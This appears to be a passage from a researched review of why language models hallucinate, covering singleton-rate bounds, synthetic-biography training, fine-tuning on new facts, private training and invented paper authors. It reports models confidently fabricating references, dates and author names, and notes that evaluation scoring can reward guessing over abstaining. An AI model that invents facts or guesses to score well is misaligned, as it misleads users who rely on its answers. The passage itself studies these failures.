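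Suppose the model's test marks a fraction q of the possible dates as valid. The true date has a 1 − q chance of being mislabeled, and a false date has a q chance. Since true and false statements each make up half of the test, the average chance of a wrong label is one half, whatever q is. Doubling it gives 1, so the errors add up to roughly the probability of encountering an unseen person, which the singleton rate estimates.

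The resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The 2 counts the valid responses to each prompt, which are the right answer and an abstention. The term with N is a margin for chance variation in the sample.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The term 2/min|E| is then 2/364, or about 0.005. The rest of the correction depends on the number of training examples.

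| Training examples | Margin for chance | Lower bound | Best known calibrated method errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

The bound guarantees errors only above about 330,000 examples, and near that threshold only if δ is almost zero. With 100 million examples, a well-calibrated model must give false answers at least 18% of the time. N is the number of statements of the relevant kind, so a corpus of trillions of tokens could still contain too few birthdays for the bound to guarantee any errors.

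A weak bound doesn't mean that a model trained on less text errs less. With a million examples, the Good-Turing estimate is accurate to within about 0.011 with 99% probability. Most of the 0.118 comes from conservative steps elsewhere in the proof.

The last column of the table comes from a simple method that Kalai and colleagues describe. It memorises every answer in the corpus, including the singletons. For people it has never seen, it abstains at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Because this method is perfectly calibrated, calibration alone doesn't force the error rate much above the singleton rate.

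The error rate in these formulas is an average over sampled responses to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts. Famous people count more because they come up more often, and abstentions count as valid responses. An error rate of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong about 18% of people, or that 18% of a user's questions will get false answers. A user who asks only about celebrities may see no errors, but if the questions are about people missing from the corpus, almost all the answers will be false unless the model abstains.

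### Invented references are not explained by singletons

The theory predicts different rates of fabrication for different kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. Capital cities appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them.

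References, like capital cities, should appear repeatedly in web text. Authors publicise their work, so even an uncited paper is usually listed on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent references, yet the 26 models in the biomedical test fabricated more than half of theirs.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Kalai and Vempala also suggest that models have limited capacity, because the same parameters must hold a great deal besides titles. GPT-4.1's errors fit this explanation. It was unreliable about the volume and page numbers of even famous papers. Thousands of reference lists repeat those numbers, so a shortage of mentions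 can hardly explain the errors.

The biomedical test also differed from the theorem's setting, because some of its passages may have had no suitable paper to cite. The theorem bounds errors only on prompts like those in training, not on prompts chosen to be difficult.

The inequality still applies when the model is at fault, because a poor model also fails the true-or-false test. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. No number of training examples would let it match "her mind" to the first prompt and "his mind" to the second. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it must be wrong at least half the time.

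Counting letters is a newer example. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. The prompt contained the information needed, so gaps in the training data cannot explain V3's mistakes.

### A test with simulated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Their facts were lines from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They repeated some lines far more often than others, and changed the singleton rate by varying how uneven the repetition was. For each setting, they trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it,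 on 10,000 lines and then had it generate another 10,000.

As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lines rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false lines stayed below the singleton rate, but this is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, which lowered the bound.

The result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can easily start with one film's details and finish with another's. For a fixed sample size, samples with fewer singletons also tend to contain fewer different films to mix up. Fabrication could therefore rise with the singleton rate even if the model doesn't spread probability over unseen facts as the theorem describes.

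Miao and Kearns also changed the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. They counted 312 of the 5,000 training lines, about 6%, one extra time. In some cases this halved the share of false lines. The repetition made the model overconfident about those 312 lines, so it generated them more often and produced fewer doubtful combinations. Counting every line an extra time had no effect, because the probabilities returned to their original values.

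They then fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies. In a test where the singleton rate was about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of T5-Small's training. The share of false statements in its free output fell by roughly 40%. But its accuracy at completing particular facts stayed near its level before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition continued to improve slowly.

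This pattern suggests that T5-Small mainly learned to generate facts it had already memorized well. That reduces errors when the prompt leaves the subject open, but it wouldn't help someone who asks for Mara Ellwick's birthday. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start to generate the repeated facts too often.

The benefit also depended on the model. Late repetition reduced fabrication in the two T5 models but increased it in two versions of GPT-2, where early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the four models. The theorem does not predict these differences, so the experiments are stronger evidence for a link between rare facts and fabrication than for repetition as a remedy.

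### Training that hides rare facts on purpose

Differentially private training offers another test, because it limits how much a model can learn from any single example. The training program caps how far each example can change the parameters and adds random noise to the updates. This makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular example was in the training data. Smaller values of a number called ε mean stronger privacy and usually more noise.

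In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a differentially private model makes more false claims, though it could in principle leave out the rare facts it failed to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were not in its original training text. They then gave it the titles of those 355 and had it write the articles. Another model split the output into claims and checked each against the real article.

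| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, pretrained without privacy | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma 1B, pretrained with ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |

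The GPT-J comparison is more informative because the fine-tuned versions started from the same model and were trained on the same text. The differences are small, and the difference between no privacy and ε = 16 on AI articles may be due to chance. Human annotators who checked a sample of those articles also found more false claims from the private model, mainly in the better articles.

VaultGemma's larger deficit is harder to interpret because Gemma 3 had different training data. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and also scored higher (49.4% and 50.3%), but it has about twice as many parameters. On science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

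The private and ordinary versions of GPT-J were trained on the same text, so the singleton rate was the same for both. The private version's additional errors must involve facts that were in the text but that the noise kept it from learning. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't cover these errors, because it applies to facts missing from the corpus. The outcome is similar, though, because the model still learns what a Wikipedia article looks like and fills in missing details with plausible ones.

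Ramesh and colleagues measured how much repetition it takes to overcome the noise. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over made-up facts about fictional capitals. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With the noise set at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. There were only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

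Private training also spread most of the models' probability across more tokens. To examine the effect on calibration, Ramesh and colleagues repeated the bigram experiment with made-up facts about who ate what and where. Adding noise to the model's counts increased fabrication steadily, whereas repeating selected examples reduced it modestly and unevenly. Both changes can make a model less calibrated, but their effect on fabrication depends on where they move the probability. Repetition moves it towards known facts, while noise can move it towards combinations that never occurred.

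### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that facts are random suits birthdays well, but it suits most other details less well because they are partly predictable. Someone's nationality and subject give clues about where they took their doctorate, so a model can sometimes guess the university correctly without having seen it stated. For details like this, the error rate could fall below the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might invent less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it can learn the habit.

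Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact can be written in only one way. They expect more errors when there are several ways, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Varied wording makes the singleton rate hard to measure in a real corpus, because a program would have to recognise every sentence that gives the same birthday. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can make a fact that appeared many times look like a singleton. The 20% used above is therefore only an illustration.

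Other simplifications probably make the bound too low for real models. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the prompts resemble those in training. Mistakes in the text and unfamiliar prompts would usually cause more errors.

### Whether next-word prediction is to blame

Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one word at a time makes no statistical difference, even though a model that has produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date whether or not it has learned the right one. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the loss for the whole document is the sum of the losses for its tokens. A model that learned to produce entire documents at once would have the same objective and, if it were calibrated, the same lower bound.

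The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues puts more emphasis on next-word prediction, which it says creates "statistical pressure towards hallucination", but the underlying theorem is the same. Developers use next-word prediction to fit models to the distribution of text, and the errors come from fitting that distribution closely with limited data.

The equivalence does not account for the limits of computation. Kalai and Vempala accept that a real model may write an opening it cannot complete truthfully. This seems to have happened with GPT-4.1's reference, which began with the first words of a real title and then departed from it. Word-by-word generation may therefore add errors in practice, but changing how the model generates text would not remove the errors the theorem predicts.

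### Why abstaining escapes the bound

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, though the title is easy to misread as a claim that no language model can avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never fabricates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system has a large δ because ordinary text contains far fewer abstentions.

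Adding more abstentions to the pretraining text wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as people do in the text, but they write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, and the facts they lack aren't necessarily the ones the model lacks. To avoid fabrications, the model has to abstain when it doesn't know the fact, and fitting the text more closely doesn't teach it to do so.

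Post-training can teach this, but it makes the model less calibrated to the original text. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates even after post-training. Pretraining can explain why several dates were plausible outputs, but not why the model still gave one. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to scoring that rewards guessing.

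## Artificial biographies: when invention appears during training

The theorem about birthdays applies only to a finished model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of made-up people to find out when in training the false answers start and what changes inside the network at that point. Confident answers about people missing from the training text appeared at the same time as knowledge of the people in it.

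### A population of made-up people

Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. A program drew each value at random, so nobody could work out Zhu's employer from Zhu's university. Because it drew the day, month and year of birth separately, some people have impossible birth dates, such as 31 February.

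The program wrote each biography by picking one of 20 sentence patterns for each attribute, filling in the values and shuffling the sentences. Zucchet and colleagues kept another five patterns per attribute for testing, with a different five for each person, so a model that had only memorised sentences would fail. By default, they trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people. Training took 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 per person.

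Unlike researchers who study web text, Zucchet and colleagues choose how often each person appears in the training text, and the people differ only in their names and random values. The text contains no errors and never goes out of date, so a wrong answer about someone who isn't in it must be made up. If learning slows after they add people, they know the added people caused it.

They compared each model with an ideal guesser that knows which values exist but nothing about any individual. The guesser gives each of the 100 degree subjects a probability of 1/100, so its loss on a subject is ln 100, or about 4.6. Its average loss over the six attributes is the "no knowledge" baseline, which follows from the number of possible values:

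| Attribute | Possible values | Loss of the ideal guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Degree subject | 100 | 4.6 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Birth date | about 75,000 | 11.2 |
| Average | | 6.8 |

A model with an average loss below 6.8 must have learned something about particular people.

### From general statistics to individuals

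Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which values follow which kind of sentence. Given "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", it spread its probability over the 100 subjects, and its loss fell to the baseline.

The loss then stayed at the baseline for a long time, during which the model got almost no attributes right. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One likely reason is that a model needs to see several biographies of the same person to learn that the values belong to the name, and in a larger population those biographies appear further apart during training.

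Finally, the loss dropped below the baseline and the model began to get individual people's attributes right. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models of up to 400 million parameters.

Although the loss hardly moved during the plateau, the network was changing. Earlier studies of larger models suggest that recall happens in three steps. First, an early attention layer combines the parts of a name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then act as a memory that turns the name into facts about the person. Finally, a late attention layer carries the requested fact to the position where the model produces its answer. Until the late layer learns to do this, training can't trace a wrong answer back to the name, so the memory receives little useful correction.

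Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. Then they restarted training from the original parameters, but replaced the new model's attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on earlier ones) with those of a saved copy given the same text. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from a copy saved after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model at that stage attends to the words that indicate the type of attribute rather than to the name.

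When the researchers changed the attention patterns, the plateau disappeared, which is good evidence that poor attention patterns delay the learning of facts. The evidence for how they do so is weaker, because the rise in attention to names during the plateau is only a correlation. A recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention, also had a plateau, so attention can't be the only mechanism that produces one.

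Once the routes exist, they work for other people too. A model trained first on a small group and then on all 128,000 people got 94.9% of attributes right. The researchers checked whether a model could do as well by ignoring some of the people. One that learned only 83,000 of them got 97.7% of their attributes right, which is 63.3% of the attributes for the whole population.

### Confident answers about strangers

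The researchers also tested the model throughout training on 16,000 people who never appeared in its training text. The best possible loss on these people is the baseline, because the text contains no information about them. The model's loss on them stayed at the baseline during the plateau. Shortly afterwards, when its loss on the people it had seen began to fall, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

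A loss above the baseline means the model favours particular wrong answers. Suppose it gives one degree subject a probability of 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 among the other 99. Since the stranger's subject is random, the favoured one is right one time in 100, and the average loss is about 6.8. Spreading the probability evenly over all 100 subjects would give a loss of 4.6.

The model could already produce false answers before this point. On the plateau, a subject sampled from its probabilities would be wrong 99 times in 100, as expected of a calibrated model under the statistical bound. Its confidence appeared along with its knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" for this overconfidence, so their result shows when confident fabrication starts rather than when false answers first appear.

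The memory in the feed-forward layers offers a plausible explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe such a memory with a simple formula. The score of an answer y for a name x is

score(y, x) = Σᵢ (uᵧ · uᵢ)(kᵢ · kₓ),

where the sum runs over all the people stored, k is the vector that represents a name and u the vector that represents an answer. Each product measures how closely two vectors match. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to explain forgetting, but it also applies to a name the model has never seen. No stored name matches a stranger's exactly, but many match in part. The program built the names from 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so about 64 people in the training text share any given surname.

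Even a partial match can produce a confident answer, because the model converts scores into probabilities exponentially. For the right subject to get a probability of 0.99, its score must exceed those of the other 99 subjects by about 9.2. If a stranger's name gives some subject half that lead, that subject gets a probability of 0.5. Before the model has stored anything, no subject has a lead, so each has a probability of 0.01. On this account, confidence about strangers grows along with recall because both depend on the same scores. Confidence should also be lower for strangers than for people the model has seen, as Zucchet and colleagues found.

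Training did not correct the model's overconfidence about strangers, because the training text contained none. Gradually adding new people during training, which might have made the model more cautious, had no significant effect. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary. They haven't identified which stored people influence the answer about a stranger, so the partial-match account, though it fits the results, remains untested.

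### What new people do to the memory of old ones

To add facts to a finished model's parameters, developers have to train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues took the model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. The loss on the original people rose to near the baseline, though the model still got some of their attributes right. It eventually learned the new biographies after much longer fine-tuning.

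Further training on familiar people had no such effect. In another run, the researchers made 8,000 of 128,000 people eight times as frequent as the rest, and the model got about 50% of the attributes right for the less frequent people. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70% without a collapse. The new people must therefore have caused the damage in the earlier runs.

The damage seems to occur in the feed-forward layers. Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the right parts of the text. Zucchet and colleagues also built a tiny network with no attention, taught it 8,192 random pairs and then fine-tuned it on new pairs. It lost the old pairs in much the same way.

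Mixing old biographies into the new ones, known as replay, let the model recover much of what it had lost and reduced the final damage, but did not prevent the initial collapse.

### The same damage in larger models

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already found a similar effect in a version of Google's PaLM 2. They tested a common conjecture that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up. They asked the base model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

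The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts it had learned. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of well-known questions correctly at the point where it did best on a separate set of questions. After 50 passes through the training set, that figure was 55.8%. A model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts scored 98.4%.

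Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but doesn't help one who wants to update the model's knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and varied which layers could change. The results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, were:

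| Layers trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

Learning new facts and losing old ones both depended on the feed-forward layers, as in the artificial biographies.

They then taught the model up to a million false facts about places. Some of the places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others had random codes for names. With a million facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the false facts used realistic names, but by at most 4 when they used codes. In smaller tests with 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic. For example, after learning that Bergadena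 is in Greece, the model might put Milan there too.

This counts against the idea that the model picks up a habit of making things up, since it learned equally many unknown facts in both cases. It also counts against the idea that the model runs short of storage space. Interference between similar names explains the results better, and fits the partial-match account of strangers. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model had answered correctly before, so fine-tuning may still make models more likely to guess about things they never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Stick to What You Know*. When they limited the training answers to what the base model already knew, two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters made fewer false claims, and the most effective version of the method also improved their refusals.

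A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still hold the old fact. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on mixtures with increasing shares of unknown facts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, to find features that rose or fell steadily with that share. Then they turned single features up or down in the most damaged models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 33.3% after training only on known facts and 17.8% after training only on unknown ones. Adjusting one feature in the model trained on unknown facts raised its accuracy to 23.8%.

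Across the three models, the version trained on known facts also got right 72–87% of the answers recovered by adjusting the leading features. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that some of the forgetting is lost access to facts the model still stores. That is plausible, but many of the recovered answers were country names, and some would come out right without any recovered memory if the adjustment only made common countries more probable. The best adjustments also pushed the features well past their levels in the undamaged model, so they didn't simply reverse what fine-tuning had done.

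### Why developers don't add each day's facts

A developer could keep a model up to date by fine-tuning it every evening on the day's news. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this on a small scale. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when each lesson repeated the same statement in two formats, and 46% when each lesson used 24 varied examples of the fact.

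In a separate test, retention of an earlier fact depended on how the researchers taught later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the earlier one. After repetitive lessons, the model could no longer use some facts, but their statements typically kept 69% of the probability they had gained when the model learned them. About two-thirds of the wrong answers about these facts contained material from a later lesson. An update can therefore create new fabrications by attaching a recent fact to the wrong subject.

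Even the varied lessons made the model worse at other tasks. After all twenty, its score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions had dropped from 81.0% to 62.3%. Ordinary news might do less damage, because most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew.

Larger and less frequent updates work better. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on billions of tokens of web text collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five also improved on older news. Average scores on thirteen general tests changed by less than one percentage point.

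The likely reason is that the models were trained on old facts again as they learned new ones, since only 30–40% of the addresses in a new web crawl had never appeared in an earlier crawl. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models kept a substantial amount of earlier knowledge when only 10% of the new training text was repeated from earlier training, especially if the repeated text covered many different facts.

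Individual answers changed more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about recent news, 25.3% of OLMo 2 7B's answers changed from wrong to right, and 13.1% changed from right to wrong. Across all 191 combinations of model and training settings, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, since random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. The models also chose from given answers, so the results don't show whether the updated models could produce a new name or date unprompted.

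Developers can therefore update a model's parameters, but a day's news is poorly suited to this because most new facts appear in few wordings at first, and the model needs varied examples of them along with plenty of old text. Öncel and colleagues also recommend updating the model before post-training, so a developer would have to repeat post-training and any safety tests after each update. Putting a new fact in the prompt is much easier. Qwen3-4B gave acceptable answers to 91% of the questions about the invented facts when the prompt included the relevant fact.

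### How far the small models are a guide

The damage from learning new facts is the finding that carries over best to other networks, since researchers have seen it in systems ranging from a toy memory to PaLM 2. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) confirms its main findings on a 32-billion-parameter model but does not test models of 70 billion parameters or more. The size of the damage is much harder to predict, because it depends on how many new facts there are, how similar their names are to old ones, and how much old text accompanies them.

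The three phases probably don't occur so neatly in a large model. It learns grammar, arithmetic and millions of facts from web text at once, and each fact has its own frequency, so there is no single plateau. Zucchet and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted facts into the training text of a large model. Each time the model encountered a fact, it assigned that fact a slightly higher probability, and the gain faded gradually when the fact stopped appearing. Repetition and forgetting mattered in both experiments, but the changes in the larger model were more gradual.

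The model's confidence about people it has not seen before is the finding least certain to carry over to training on web text. The artificial names give no clue to the answers, whereas a real name may hint at a nationality or a generation, and a model that uses the hint is sometimes right. Web text also introduces unfamiliar names throughout pretraining, often only once, and training penalises a confident wrong guess about each of them. In the basic experiment, every person appeared about 32 times, in many different wordings. Most real people get far less coverage, though a few get far more.

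## Authors of 9,108 papers: how often a fact is repeated and how often it is invented

GPT-4.1 reproduced famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, but that evidence came from one model and 100 records. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, looked for the same pattern in 9,108 real papers. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it, without letting the models search the web.

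The papers came from a random sample of 10 million records in a 2019 database of publications. After filtering, 1.92 million English-language journal and conference papers remained, half of them with seven citations or fewer. The researchers took up to 100 papers from each of eight disciplines in each of 13 citation bands, which run from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096. Highly cited papers are therefore much more common in the final sample than in the literature. The bands distinguish many levels of repetition, unlike the singleton rate in the birthday theorem, which only separates facts that appear once from the rest.

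### Why citations stand in for repetition

The developers of these models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often it names a paper's authors. Citation counts are a reasonable substitute because each citation puts the paper's title and at least some of its authors' names in another reference list. Highly cited papers also appear in syllabuses and on Wikipedia.

Zhong and colleagues checked citation count as a substitute for repetition by searching Google for the titles and full author lists of about 6,000 papers. The raw hit counts were useless because a short title can match unrelated pages. For example, "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, which has no citations, returned 49.3 million hits. After the researchers removed the highest fifth of hit counts in each citation band, papers averaged about 3 hits in every band up to 128 citations. The average rose above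 that point, reaching 282 for the most cited papers.

The researchers also searched two open training corpora for each title and its first author. In the corpus used to train the language model OLMo 2, the average count rose from 0.02 in the lowest band to 661 in the highest. A few papers account for most of these mentions. The median was zero in every band except the highest, where it was 4.5. The search probably missed mentions of many papers with a count of zero, because it depended on exact formatting. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the average for the highest band dropped from 661 to 18.

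Both checks show that citation counts separate famous papers from obscure ones, but they provide much less evidence that a paper with 100 citations appears more often than one with five. The counts also date from September 2025, so some citations may be too recent to have influenced the models.

### Scoring a list of names

An answer can be partly right, so the researchers scored each list with

error = (invented + omitted) / (correct + invented + omitted).

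Fader, Hardie and Lee wrote the 2005 marketing paper whose title GPT-4.1 got partly right. If a model listed Fader, Hardie and two people who didn't work on the paper, it would have two correct names, two invented ones and one omission, for an error of 3/5, or 0.6. A name counts as correct if the surname and first initial match, whatever its position in the list.

Inventing and omitting names rose and fell together, so a combined score does not hide opposite trends here. In every citation band, the share of the models' names that were wrong was within about two percentage points of the share of real authors they left out. The models usually gave a list of plausible length, so they generally replaced each author they missed with an invented name.

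For papers with a single author, the models added co-authors, giving 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were invented. They gave more names for single-author papers in medicine (3.1), where large teams are normal, than in mathematics (2.1). The models seem to have learned how many authors a paper in each field usually has, and to apply that even when they can't name the right person. The added names also raise the error score, since a model that names the sole author correctly and adds one other person gets an error score of 0.5.

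The invented names also follow the general statistics of the literature. A program that guesses ethnicity from surnames classed 17.3% of the invented names as Chinese, compared with 16.2% of the names in the dataset.

### From obscure papers to famous ones

For papers with 0–2 citations, all three models had an average error above 0.98. For the most cited papers, the error was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came above 128 citations, where the number of search hits also began to rise. Averaged over the three models, the share of invented names was 98% in the lowest band, 90% at 65–128 citations, 58% at 1,025–2,048 and 24% above 4,096. There is no sudden change near either of Niimi's proposed thresholds.

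After adjusting for the number of authors, title length, year and field, Zhong and colleagues estimate that each doubling of citations cuts the odds of error by 34–36%. The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct result. One doubling lowers an error rate of 0.75 to about 0.66, but it lowers an error rate of 0.98 only to 0.97, which is why the lower citation bands look so similar.

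Most papers are in those lower citation bands, so the sample makes the models look better than a random sample would. GPT-4o's average error in the sample was 0.91. If the sample had the same mix of citation counts as the full 1.92 million papers, the average would be about 0.97.

The pattern held for every model in every discipline. It was strongest in computer science and weakest in materials science, where errors were also most common. Zhong and colleagues suggest that materials science papers are more often behind paywalls. Citation counts predict a band's average result well, but they are a poor guide to a model's result on a single paper, where correlations ranged from −0.39 to −0.47 across the three models.

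Repetition is the obvious explanation, though nobody changed how often these papers appeared in the training text. Highly cited papers also tend to have well-known authors. A model could guess correctly by associating a famous name with a subject, without having learned who wrote the paper, and the statistical adjustments did not account for fame. The artificial biographies are better evidence for cause and effect because the researchers set how often each person appeared.

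The prompt also gave the models no way to decline, because it told them to return only a comma-separated list of names. The 0.98 therefore shows how little they could recall about obscure papers, but it probably overstates how often a chatbot would give invented authors. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests. A model that declined mainly on obscure papers could even invent fewer authors for them than for moderately known ones. Zhong and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

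### Whether the models know the authors they fail to name

A model can fail to name an author because it never learned the name or because it can't retrieve what it learned. Zhong and colleagues argue that retrieval is the main problem. They base this on a multiple-choice test that gave GPT-4o the same 9,108 titles, each with the real author list and three false lists of equal length.

In the original version, the false lists were random names from the same discipline. The researchers then made two harder versions. In one, each false list was the real list with one name replaced by someone from the same discipline. In the other, the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author, and the first author stayed in place. (For single-author papers, the false answers in this version were three collaborators.)

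They corrected the scores for guessing by subtracting 0.25 from the share of right answers and dividing by 0.75. In the lowest band, GPT-4o chose the right list 84% of the time, or 79% after the correction. The first results column below shows 1 minus GPT-4o's error when it had to produce the names itself.

| Citations | Naming the authors | Choosing: random names | Choosing: one name from the discipline | Choosing: one collaborator |
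|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

A model chooses the right names far more often than it can produce them itself, but it can choose correctly without knowing who wrote the paper. A real team often comes from one country or research group, while names drawn at random from all of medicine are unlikely to belong together. The title can also suggest a country, or a subject that the model connects with certain researchers. Such clues probably explain much of the original result, because the score for the least cited papers fell from 79% to 53% when collaborators replaced the random names.

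Even the harder versions can reveal the answer if the replacements fall in different positions. Suppose the real authors are A, B and C, and the false lists are X, B, C; A, Y, C; and A, B, Z. Each real author appears in three of the four options and each false one in only one, so a reader who has never heard of any of them can pick the real list. This would help explain why swapping in a single name from the same discipline made almost no difference in the lowest band.

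The claim is also hard to reconcile with the check on citation counts. In the open corpora, papers with 0–2 citations hardly ever appeared alongside their first author. If GPT-4o's training text is similar, it may have nothing to retrieve for many of these papers. Retrieval failure is more believable for papers with a few hundred citations, which the training text is more likely to contain. GPT-4o rarely named those papers' authors, yet it scored about 80% even against collaborators.

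Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, measured how often language models can choose the right answer by guessing alone. They asked three versions of OLMo 2 four-option questions about events after the models' release, and removed every question that any version had answered correctly without the options. The models still chose correctly 33–44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the largest did best. GPT-4o may be better still at ruling out unlikely answers.

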